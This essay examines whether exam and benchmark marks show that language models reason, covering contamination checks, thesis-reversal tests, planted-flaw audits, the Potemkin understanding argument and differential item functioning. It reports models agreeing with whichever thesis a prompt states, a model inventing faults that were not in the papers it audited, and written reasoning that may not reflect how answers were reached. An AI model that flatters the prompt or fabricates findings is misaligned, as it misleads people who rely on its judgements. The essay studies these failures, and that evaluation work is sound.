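An easy way to check whether a model has seen published questions before is to reword them and see whether its marks fall. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports such a test on MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The researchers found signs of exposure for 13.8% of the questions. Rewording lowered the accuracy of six models by 7.0 percentage points on average, and by 19.8 points in both law and ethics.

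Some of that drop may have another cause. The answer to a legal or ethical question can depend on a single word, so rewording the question may make it harder or change the right answer. The researchers also ranked science and technology subjects as the most exposed, so it is less clear that exposure explains the large drops in law and ethics.

Another check is to give a model the start of a question and ask it to write the rest. *KMMMU* (2026) describes giving three leading models the first 35% of Korean exam questions with their pictures, sometimes along with the name and year of the exam. If the models had memorised the questions, they should have continued them accurately, and the name and year should have helped. The researchers found no strong evidence of memorisation. But the check detects only memory of a question's wording, and a model could have learned the usual argument from many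 essays on the topic without being able to reproduce any of them.

The surest way to check whether a model reasoned its answer is to use prompts that nobody has published. The First Proof project does this with research problems in mathematics. In its second batch, in June 2026, the best model got six or seven of ten problems basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. Another test, ARC-AGI-3, puts a player in an unfamiliar game and counts the actions needed to complete each level. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model was at least as efficient as people on the levels it completed. Neither test involves essays, but it is hard to see how recall alone could produce these results.

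For an essay, a new prompt isn't enough if an old argument answers it, as could easily happen with a new question about Gallipoli.

### The same question with the thesis reversed

To find out whether a model judges a thesis or just builds a case for it, a tester can ask it to evaluate the thesis and then, in a separate conversation, to evaluate the opposite. For example, one prompt might claim that wars with Turkey weakened seventeenth-century Poland more than wars with Sweden did, and the other might swap the two countries. A simple measure of the pull towards the prompt is

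P(agrees with the thesis) + P(agrees with its opposite) − 1.

A writer who agrees with one thesis and disagrees with its opposite scores 0. One who agrees with everything scores 1, and one who disagrees with everything scores −1. If GPT-5.4 agreed with two-thirds of the weak theses and 95% of their opposites, it would score 0.62. Trzoss and colleagues ran only half of such a test, so they can't tell whether GPT-5.4 tends to agree with whatever thesis it receives or was wrong about those topics. A writer who tossed a coin each time would also score 0 on average, so the tester still has to check whether the verdicts are right.

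*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) reports a version of this test with moral dilemmas. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, endorsed an action 24% of the time when asked whether someone should take it, and 77% of the time when asked whether they should not. A model that judged the action itself would have endorsed it about equally often with both wordings. In a comparison that included other wordings, American commercial models shifted by about 17 percentage points, while the shift in Chinese commercial models was small enough to be due to chance.

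Some of these models may have misread the word "not", which is a different fault from a tendency to agree. Swapping Turkey for Sweden avoids this problem because neither prompt contains a negative.

A model's verdict can also depend on which arguments the prompt includes. *Echoes of Agreement* (2025) found that four older models shifted towards whichever side the supplied arguments supported. Open-minded people also change their views when they hear a good argument, so this shift is a fault only if bad arguments move the model as far as good ones do. A tester should therefore try both kinds.

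A well-made case is also weak evidence of how the writer chose a side. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), four models argued both for and against positions they had favoured beforehand. The judge rated their arguments against those positions as clearer and more relevant than their arguments for them, and the models tended to cite more evidence when arguing against. Human debaters practise arguing well for a side they don't hold, and examiners want that skill on an "argue" prompt, but on an "evaluate" prompt the candidate is supposed to choose the side because of the evidence.

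A tougher test keeps the thesis and changes the evidence. In the passage about the mayor's free buses, car traffic fell by 4% after the buses became free. The tester could support the mayor's claim by adding that traffic rose by 3% over the same year in a similar town that kept its fares. In another version, traffic in that town also fell by 4%, which undermines the claim. A stock answer about correlation and causation would fit both versions, so a model that relied on it would probably give the same verdict on both.

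### A source with a planted flaw

Fluent prose can earn an answer higher marks than its reasoning deserves, especially from machine markers. *IdeaTaste* (2026) provides some evidence that the presentation of models' writing is stronger than its substance. Six models wrote research proposals based on the literature up to 2025, and experts compared the proposals with papers that researchers published in 2026, without knowing which were which. The proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Published papers are a demanding standard because weaker ideas are often dropped before publication, but that doesn't explain why the gap was smallest in presentation.

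A tester can plant a flaw in a source, ask the model to evaluate the source, and mark the answer on whether it identifies the flaw, so that good prose can't make up for poor judgement. *FLAWS* (2025) describes a way to do this with scientific papers. A model lists a paper's main claims, then alters the text to introduce an error that undermines one of them. The error must be conceptual, fit its surroundings, and be detectable from the text alone. Such an error is harder to find than a misspelt name or an impossible date, and finding it takes some grasp of the argument.

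The tester also needs a rule for what counts as finding the flaw. In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025), an answer passes if it contains at least one valid critique, meaning a passage that identifies a specific flaw and clearly explains it. This rules out vague remarks such as "more research is needed". But an answer that made twenty complaints, nineteen of them wrong, would also pass. A tester should therefore give the model sound versions of the source as well, and calculate

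share of flawed sources in which it finds the flaw − share of sound sources in which it reports one.

A model that finds 90% of the flaws but also objects to 80% of the sound sources would score only 0.1.

A model asked to find flaws may invent them. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted 450 faults, including reversed meanings and absurd insertions, in 150 academic papers and tested Gemini 3.0 Pro on 60 of them. When they gave it a large batch at once, it reported faults that were not in any document, such as a "telepathic squirrel". The invented faults resembled the planted ones in style, so a marker who didn't check them against the papers could easily have given credit for them.

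Models can also miss errors that matter, or deduct few marks for them. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) describes an experiment with seven copies of a student-style project, each with a different planted error. Several models graded each copy three times. The sound version averaged 95%. The only error that lowered the mark substantially was a script that generated random numbers and presented them as data from the US Geological Survey. The copy that named the wrong source for its data still averaged 93%. Another copy made essentially the mayor's mistake, claiming a causal effect when the analysis had estimated only an association, and its mark was not substantially lower either. A grader can notice an error but deduct few marks for it, so a tester would have to read the graders' comments to know which errors they missed.

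In some models, the ability to follow an argument is quite separate from the ability to question its premises. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested sixteen open-weight models on chains of simple rules such as "if A, then B". Most could follow a chain of 128 steps almost without error. But when the premises contradicted one another, models without special training in reasoning almost never detected the contradiction, and usually answered as if the chain were sound. Models with that training did better but were still unreliable. A test that rewarded only correct deductions would have missed this weakness.

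Models may also be better at noticing missing information than false information. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) describes a problem about a seller called Jones that doesn't state a price. When the question added that Jones was born in Ohio and asked for the total in dollars, the model replied that it couldn't be worked out. When the question instead added an invented price of $3, the model multiplied by 3 without comment. Accepting the price is arguably correct, because exam candidates learn to accept whatever follows "given that". Models failed more clearly on reading passages, where they sometimes introduced an invented figure with the words "The passage states".

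A similar test uses mathematics, where the flaw in a question is indisputable. *BrokenMath*, a paper from the research institute INSAIT in Sofia, describes 504 false theorems adapted from 2025 competition problems. Even GPT-5 produced supposed proofs of some of them.

Models may do worse when they aren't asked to evaluate anything. In *RPCBench* (2026), eleven models were asked for recommendations, but the requests rested on flawed premises. On average, the models noticed the flaw about 52% of the time. When they did, most could say where it was and respond sensibly. Their main weakness was therefore that they were often not disposed to question a premise.

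### Whether a model can only mimic critical thinking

Zaphir and colleagues hold that generative AI can only mimic critical thinking and that it "does not think and so does not have metacognition" (thinking about one's own thinking). They give no argument for either claim, though failures like those above may seem to support the first. Their vulnerability ratings don't depend on either claim.

The word "mimic" can express two claims about a model. The first is that it looks like a critical thinker in familiar cases but fails in others, as an actor who plays a surgeon would fail at a real operation. The second is that what happens inside the model isn't thinking, however well it performs.

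When a model misses a planted flaw, that is evidence that it performs poorly on critical-thinking tasks, but poor evidence that it does not reason. Students also overlook flaws, agree with bad theses and misread the word "not", and nobody concludes that they cannot think. A model that found every flaw would refute the claim that chat models perform poorly on these tasks, but it might have found the flaws without reasoning.

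The main reply to the claim about process comes from functionalism, the view in philosophy of mind that what makes something a mental state is what causes it, how it interacts with other states and what behaviour it leads to. For example, the belief that it is raining is whatever state typically results from seeing rain and, combined with a desire to stay dry, leads someone to pick up an umbrella. That state could be in a brain or a computer. On this view, a process in a model is evaluation, and it is a mistake to call it "mimicry", if it takes in evidence, changes the verdict when the evidence changes and rejects claims that the evidence contradicts.

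Even for a functionalist, a high mark doesn't show that an answer was reasoned, because functionalists care about how an answer comes about as well as how good it is. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds conversations by looking up each reply in an enormous stored list of sensible conversations. Its replies would be as good as a person's, but Block thought it obvious that the machine had no intelligence. A functionalist can agree, because nothing in the machine does the job of weighing evidence. A model that recited a memorised essay would be like Block's machine on a small scale. Changing the evidence in the bus passage is therefore useful to functionalists too, because it tests whether the verdict depends on the evidence at all.

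Some philosophers, such as John Searle, deny that running the right program is enough for real understanding. If they are right, a model could pass every test of performance without thinking. Failing a test wouldn't show that it lacked understanding either, since on their view a model could understand and still perform badly. Someone who wants to know whether to rely on a model to check a colleague's report can test how well it checks reports without resolving this dispute.

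### What written reasoning leaves out

Many chat models can write out reasoning before they answer, and "justify" prompts require reasons in the answer itself. This text may not accurately show how the model reached its conclusion.

People's own accounts of their reasons are often wrong. In a study published in 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair furthest to the right. When asked why, nobody mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it could have had any effect.

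A model may also write steps that it didn't need to reach its answer. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on ten sets of questions without writing out any reasoning. If a model can reach an answer without writing any steps, a reader can't assume that the answer depended on the steps when it does write them. A tester can investigate by changing one step and having the model continue from there. If the conclusion never changes, that step probably didn't produce it.

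A marker is still right to give credit for a sound justification, because how the model produced an argument doesn't affect the argument's quality.

### Judgements that someone can check

Essay marks would be better evidence of reasoning if there were an independent way to know which verdict was right. Some other tasks come closer to providing one. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which one experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal in 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for experienced researchers. Only the choice counted, so a model couldn't gain credit by defending a bad choice in good prose.

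The researchers' preferences don't prove which proposal was better. Ten of them scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale, with strong confidence. Without the discussion and the filter for confidence, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

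In a simple model, each researcher independently matches a shared standard with probability *q*, so two researchers agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². An agreement rate of 77% implies a *q* of about 0.87, and Fable 5's score of 60% then implies that it matches the standard about 64% of the time. With 92 pairs, the 95% range around that score runs from about 50% to 70%, and the true range is probably wider because the same proposals appear in several pairs. Fable 5 may therefore have been only slightly better than chance.

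Some of the errors had little to do with the merits of the proposals. Reversing the order of a pair changed models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, an effect similar to the one on the shoppers. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had inspired it, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed that question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. GPT-5.4's Polish essays may reflect a similar tendency to give the prompt too much weight.

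Models do far better on calculations in theoretical physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems whose answers are easy to check and hard to guess. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them when it could search the web, at an average cost of under $3 each, and 46 when it could not. Each score comes from a single run.

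These problems also show how to expose an answer that relies too much on memory. Experts often made a new problem by altering one from a paper they had published. One problem about black holes changes a published calculation from five-dimensional spacetime to four. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 found the paper and used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged, which gave the wrong answer. An examiner can likewise change a familiar case in an essay prompt so that the usual verdict no longer fits.

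Astra's success depended partly on prior exposure. Several problems need detailed formulas from the literature, and Astra solved most of these without web access. Chandra and colleagues infer that it had memorised large parts of that literature. They also can't rule out leaks, because some experts had used AI tools to work out their solutions. But remembering a formula is different from remembering an answer, and as far as they know, none of the answers was public.

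A low mark can be as misleading as a high one, because the test itself may be faulty. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several of Astra's other answers wrong, then discovered that the answers were correct and the experts' solutions contained errors. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts checked six physics tests and found flaws in all of them, such as wrong solutions, ambiguous questions or grading mistakes. Faults in the tests' own materials accounted for 63% of the error cases that the experts checked.

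The physics problems required known methods, and someone else had chosen the question. In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, current models don't share physicists' sense of which problems are interesting, and are poor at switching to an easier problem when the first is too hard. The researchers say they can't quantify this, but it fits the results from TASTE.

The mathematical proofs of 2026 are stronger evidence that models can reason. Chandra and colleagues describe how AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and proved a famous conjecture in percolation, the study of how connected clusters form in random networks. Both proofs have versions that a computer can check line by line. The models could not have recalled a finished proof, because none existed, and writing style does not affect whether a proof passes the check. Some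 of the year's results came from agents prompted by people with no formal mathematical expertise, who are unlikely to have supplied the key ideas.

Models have proved new theorems, so a weak essay or a missed flaw in a source no longer shows that they cannot reason. But those proofs don't show that only a writer who evaluated the material could have met the marking criteria. A model that can prove a new theorem may still answer a familiar essay question from memory, just as a mathematician recalls seven times eight without working it out.

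## Whether an exam made for people measures the same thing in a model

A student who writes a good evaluation of a theory can usually do related things, such as explaining the theory to a friend or spotting a weak study of it in the news. Teachers rely on this when they treat a mark as a sign of ability. Anyone who calls a chat model "an A student" assumes that a mark predicts the same things about a model as it does about a student.

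People use a chat model's answer to one question to judge how it would do on others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) predicted how people's expectations would change after seeing one answer, in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Someone who sees a wrong answer about chemistry will probably reconsider how the model would do on metabolism, but a right answer about a TV sitcom won't change what they expect of its arithmetic. This is a sensible way to judge a person, but it may not be sensible for a model.

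### Why a few questions are enough for people

An exam covers a tiny part of what a candidate might have to do. It works for people partly because they can rarely write a good answer without understanding the subject. A researcher quoted in the Science News article *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* calls understanding "a prerequisite for the ability to generate the correct text" in humans.

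An exam made for people also works because people's mistakes follow patterns. In subtraction, some children take the smaller digit from the larger in every column. They answer 52 − 38 with 26 instead of 14, and a teacher who recognises the pattern can predict that they will answer 73 − 46 with 33. John Seely Brown and Richard Burton described errors of this kind in 1978. Adults have their own patterns. For *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, people answered questions about a scene after a movement. They got 84% right when the movement made no difference to the answer and 68.5% when it did, because they tended to answer as if nothing had moved.

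*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) describes an experiment in which people re-answered everyday reasoning questions they had gotten wrong. Their first and second answers were only moderately consistent, so some of the errors were probably slips rather than systematic mistakes.

Still, examiners know roughly what mistakes to look for in students' answers. They write wrong options that match common misconceptions, and mark schemes that penalise what weak students tend to do, such as describing a theory instead of judging it. A model may not make these mistakes, and may make others that the exam doesn't test for. The Polish history essays that got nearly full marks while supporting a weak thesis may be an example.

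### The Potemkin argument

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) turned this worry into a formal argument in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They start with all the texts relevant to a concept, such as every poem that might be a haiku. An *interpretation* is a function *f* that gives each text *x* a 1 if it counts as valid and a 0 if not. One interpretation, *f*\*, is correct. The set *F*ₕ contains every interpretation a person might have, including the mistaken ones.

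A *keystone set* *S* is a minimal set of texts that nobody with a mistaken interpretation would get entirely right:

if *f* is in *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.

Suppose people misunderstand haikus in only two ways. Some think the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables instead of 5, 7 and 5, and others think any three-line poem is a haiku. Then one question is enough to tell who knows the correct rule, because only they will reject a poem with 5, 8 and 5 syllables.

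A model might reject that poem too, but miscount the syllables whenever a line contains the word "fire". No person in the example makes that mistake, so the examiner has no question to detect it. The model then gets the whole keystone set right even though its interpretation is wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages supposedly built to impress visitors. If *F*ₗ is the set of interpretations that models can have, keystone questions are a valid test of models when *F*ₗ = *F*ₕ, or even when *F*ₗ only lies inside *F*ₕ, so that models make no kinds of mistake that people don't.

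To find out whether models make other kinds of mistake, the researchers used definitions as keystones, reasoning that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands what one is. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to classify examples of the concepts, generate new ones under set constraints, and edit texts so that they did or did not fit a concept.

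The *potemkin rate* is the share of these tasks that a model got wrong after defining the concept correctly. For classification, where guessing is right half the time, the researchers doubled the rate so that a value of 1 means the model did no better than chance.

| Task | Potemkin rate, all models | Range across models | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | 0.47–0.66 | About 28% |
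| Generate | 0.40 | 0.23–0.62 | 40% |
| Edit | 0.40 | 0.29–0.52 | 40% |

GPT-4o once correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then seemed to recognise that they didn't. Mancoridis and colleagues tested for such contradictions by having each model produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, say which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, compared with about 2% for the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

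Mancoridis and colleagues also tried an automated method. When a model answered a multiple-choice question correctly, it wrote five related questions, answered them, and later graded the answers. The grade differed from the expected one in about 31% of cases. The researchers regard this as a lower bound on the rate of potemkins, because a model that misunderstands a concept may also mark its own wrong answers as correct. But a mismatch can also occur when the model understands the concept, for instance if it wrote an ambiguous question or made an arithmetic mistake.

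### How much of the argument survives

Mancoridis and colleagues didn't measure how often people fail the tasks in their experiment. In *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critic on the forum LessWrong objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, but guesses that people would fail less often than the models did. Mancoridis and colleagues answer with examples of mistakes that, in their view, nobody who understood the concept would make.

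The tasks themselves are another difficulty. A model asked to write a slant rhyme about gratitude that uses dialogue and the word "gravity" could fail by breaking one of those constraints, even if it can correctly define a slant rhyme. The bias questions used Reddit posts, and the answer counted as correct was the majority opinion of three psychologists, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable disagreements with that majority.

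Defining a concept is an easy test, and few examiners would accept a definition as proof of understanding. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* also reports a stricter test, in which a model had to define the concept and classify up to four examples correctly. The researchers then counted the model as understanding the concept only if it got ten more examples right. Models did so in 19% of cases after passing the definition test alone, and in 40% after also classifying four examples correctly. The researchers call this gain modest, but ten out of ten is a severe standard. If each answer had the same independent chance *p* of being right, the chance of ten right answers would be *p*¹⁰, so *p* would be about 0.85 in the first case and 0.91 in the second. A model that is right nine times out of ten may be careless or unreliable, but it is hard to argue that it only appears to understand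 the concept.

The argument still holds despite these objections. If a model can pass a keystone set and still have the wrong interpretation, passing doesn't prove that the model understands, even if it would prove that a person does. But real exams don't prove that people understand either. It matters more to someone reading a mark how much a good definition or essay raises the chance of good work elsewhere, and whether it raises that chance as much for models as for people. The experiment has no human results, so it can't make that comparison.

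The seven models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and later results are mixed. In *TempoBench* (2025), leading models got 75% to 96% of steps right when following a system's rules, but at most 66% of the causes they named were correct. This resembles the gap between defining and applying, though people may well find identifying causes harder than following rules too. But *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), which covers tests of whether a model can work out what other people know and believe, reports that newer models are far less easily confused by strange prompts. SimpleBench, a set of over 200 everyday reasoning questions, was designed to show people outperforming models. Nine people averaged 83.7%, and its makers have since crossed out their claim that this beats every model.

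### Matching people and models by overall score

Test designers check whether a question works the same way in two groups by looking for *differential item functioning*. This occurs when people from different groups who do equally well on the rest of the test have different chances of getting the question right. Designers normally look for it to find unfair questions, such as a mathematics problem in difficult English that penalises pupils who are still learning the language.

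Comparing students' and models' average scores on the question isn't enough. Suppose 100 students and 100 model runs answer the same question, and the tester sorts them by their scores on all the other questions.

| Score on the other questions | Students who got it right | Model runs that got it right |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 of 80 (50%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| High | 18 of 20 (90%) | 56 of 80 (70%) |
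| All | 58 of 100 (58%) | 62 of 100 (62%) |

The models do slightly better than the students overall, but only because more of their runs are in the high group. Among runs and students of equal ability, the models do 20 points worse, so something about this question is harder for them.

In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (2026), Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues applied the method to people and six chatbots, an older and a newer version each of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Each chatbot took each of two multiple-choice tests 20 times. One was a 22-question chemistry test taken by 931 school students, and the other was the 40-question quantitative part of a university entrance exam taken by over 4,800 people.

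Their preferred version of the method fits this equation for each question:

log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = β₀ + β₁*R* + β₂*G* + β₃*RG*.

*P* is the chance of a right answer, *R* is the score on the other questions, and *G* is 1 for a chatbot and 0 for a person. If β₂ and β₃ are both zero, only ability matters and the question works the same way for both groups. A non-zero β₂ means one group has an advantage, and a non-zero β₃ means the advantage changes with ability.

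The equation found differences between chatbots and people on ten of the 22 chemistry questions and ten of the 40 entrance exam questions. To check for false alarms, the researchers replaced the chatbots with random groups of people 50 times. A simpler method repeatedly found differences even when comparing people with other people. The equation rarely did, except on a few chemistry questions that also did a poor job of separating strong students from weak ones.

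Students and chatbots can get similar total scores on an exam while doing well on different questions. On the 22 chemistry questions, students averaged 71% and the chatbots 76%. But on question 6, which used a diagram, students got 92% and the chatbots 48%. On question 17, about changes in mass, students got 48% and the chatbots 98%.

Two chemistry experts examined the questions that the equation had singled out. The chatbots had an advantage when the wrong options reflected common misconceptions. Many students, for example, think that table salt consists of atoms, when it is a lattice of ions. The chatbots did worse when they had to interpret incomplete diagrams, notice what a phrase implied or carry out long calculations. This fits the Potemkin argument, because a question designed to detect a misconception in students reveals little about whether a model understands chemistry if models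 don't have that misconception.

The study doesn't show that current models have these weaknesses. The newer chatbots did much better overall than the older ones, and the 48% score on question 6 could have come from the three newer ones nearly always getting it right and the three older ones nearly never doing so. Twenty runs of one chatbot are also probably much more alike than twenty students' answers. Zeinfeld and colleagues acknowledge that the newer chatbots may have seen the questions in training.

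Researchers could use the same method on essays by treating each criterion as a question. They would take student and model essays with equal marks on the other criteria and compare their marks on one criterion, such as significance, on which GPT-4 did badly in 2023. If the model essays still scored lower, a student and a model with the same total mark would have different strengths.

### Right once and right every time

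An exam mark also suggests that the candidate could do the same or a similar task again. A student who can count the mugs in a picture today can count them tomorrow, or count the plates instead. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses 544 elementary prompts to test whether this holds for models. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, describes the prompts as 136 families of four closely related tasks. One prompt asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

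The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. With repeated attempts, they could solve every family. But they answered all four variants correctly on every attempt for an average of only 85.8% of families, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Weaker models had much larger gaps.

A small error rate is enough to produce a drop like this. A model that is right 97% of the time, independently on each answer, gets four answers in a row right only 0.97⁴ ≈ 89% of the time. Models were also unusually likely to get these questions wrong, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a prompt that at least one of five models had got wrong in four attempts. The failure rate on ordinary easy questions should be lower. Of the wrong answers, 73% were errors of visual perception, which written essay prompts seldom test.

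Inconsistency matters little to a student who needs only one good answer, but an employer who has a model check hundreds of reports needs it to be right nearly every time. To test for consistency, a researcher could write four versions of the free-bus passage, each with a different town and flaw, and count the model as able to evaluate such arguments only if it passes all four repeatedly. A fair comparison would hold students to the same standard, since people are inconsistent too.

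### Whether a test needs a settled construct

A *construct* is social scientists' term for a quality they can't measure directly, such as intelligence or critical thinking. *Construct validity* is how well a test measures the construct it is supposed to measure. Many tests of models give little evidence of it. Researchers compare models using standard tests called benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviews 445 benchmark articles from leading conferences and warns that a high score may be irrelevant or misleading if the test has low construct validity.

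*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) summarises some of the review's findings. Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Many benchmarks had contested or unclear definitions of what they measured, and 27% relied at least partly on convenience sampling, using whatever items are easiest to get. Researchers use past exam papers because they are available and come with mark schemes, not because anyone chose them to represent critical thinking, so they are a convenience sample too.

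One way to check whether tests measure a particular ability, or construct, is to compare results from several of them. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that tests of the same ability should give similar results (*convergent validity*) and that the pattern of correlations should also distinguish that ability from others (*discriminant validity*). If "evaluate" essays measure critical thinking, models that do well on them in history should also do well in biology, and those two sets of marks should agree with each other more than with marks for spelling. Discriminant validity is hard to establish with models because newer ones tend to be better than older ones at almost everything, so history marks might predict spelling marks as well as they predict biology marks.

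Someone who only wants to predict a model's scores can reply that none of this is necessary. Mancoridis and colleagues point out that nobody thinks a program that classifies X-rays understands vision. People only want to know whether it will do as well on the next X-rays. Likewise, a model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on another random sample from the same source, whether or not it understands anything. GPT-5.5's grades on eight law finals are therefore decent evidence about its grade on a ninth at the same school, and a university can use them without defining legal reasoning.

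This reply is sound, but it covers only questions like those in the sample, and the workplace report that a manager wants a model to check comes from a different source. To extend the prediction to such reports, researchers need either a reason to think both tasks depend on the same ability, which relies on the construct again, or direct evidence that models with better essay marks also check reports better. They could collect that evidence by giving both tasks to a dozen models, and the result would be useful even if nobody agreed on what critical thinking is.

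The link between a model's exam marks and its other skills can also weaken over time. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity’s Last Exam* (2026) discusses a set of very hard expert questions. It argues that rising scores mean only that models have got better at that exam's kind of question, because developers now treat the exam as a target. Likewise, if developers trained models on essay prompts, essay marks could rise without the models getting any better at checking reports.

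Models have scored much lower on some tests of real work than on exams. According to The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026), popular models scored below 25% in July when researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tested them on job tasks from more than 50 industries. The contrast with A grades in law is a good reason not to assume that exam success transfers to work, but it doesn't show how poorly that success transfers, because the tasks, the models and the standard for success all differed.

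### What a failure shows

People also read too much into low marks. Vafa and colleagues predict that someone who sees a model get a basic question about colour wrong will probably expect less of it in advanced chemistry. That would be reasonable with a person, but a model's failure on an easy task is weak evidence of how it will do on harder ones. AI systems proved major theorems in a year when leading models still sometimes miscounted coffee mugs.

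A model's failure on a task is evidence that it cannot do the task only if no reasonable change to the test conditions would have helped. In the desert artwork task, ChatGPT invented an artwork because it hadn't seen the exhibition, and a student who hadn't been there couldn't have done the task either.

As with the physics tests, when a model gets a question wrong, the fault may be in the question or the answer key. *From Small to Large* (2026) describes 107 medical questions that all twelve models tested got wrong. One question depended on a figure missing from the dataset. In another, a typo had garbled the option marked correct. No clinician checked the questions, so the researchers recommend reviewing them instead of calling them faulty. In the examples, the models had all chosen the same answer. Such agreement is a useful warning sign, but models can also share a mistake. *The Answer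 Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a closer check of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the set discussed by the University of Sydney. In 16 of them, the official answer was incorrect or physically impossible.

A model may also get a question wrong because of how it is worded. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) describes testing models on several versions of each question that differ in form but not in meaning. An ability is *reliable* if the model gets every version right, *brittle* if it gets only some right and *absent* if it gets none right. A single wrong answer doesn't show whether the ability is brittle or absent. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* argues that older models largely had the skills for those tasks but that odd prompts easily disrupted them. An essay prompt can cause a similar problem if it leaves out what the marker expects.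 At Lancaster, ChatGPT passed one essay out of five with a basic prompt and all five with more help.

Bad luck is easier to deal with, because the arithmetic for a run of passes also works for a run of failures. At 95% confidence, a model that fails five times out of five could still have a success rate as high as 45%, and one that fails twenty times out of twenty could have a rate as high as 14%. One success is more informative than several failures, because it shows that the model can do the task, unless it guessed or had seen the answer.

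The claim that a model cannot do a task is easiest to defend when the reason for its failure is known. Early ChatGPT, for example, could not process the figures in the chemistry papers. That was a limit on the model's input, not its reasoning, and current versions no longer have it.

Without such a reason, a tester has to rule out the other explanations. Suppose a model keeps missing the main weakness in the mayor's argument, that no similar town provides a comparison, even though the passage contains everything needed to find it. The tester can confirm that ordinary students find the weakness, then reword the prompt, run it many times, give the model more time to reason and tell it to look for other explanations of the fall in traffic. If the model succeeds only after that last instruction, it has at least some of the skill but didn't use it unprompted, which matters to anyone who plans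 to rely on it without checking its work. If it still fails every time, the tester can conclude that this version can't do this task with these kinds of help. That doesn't show that chat models in general can't evaluate arguments, and a new version might succeed.
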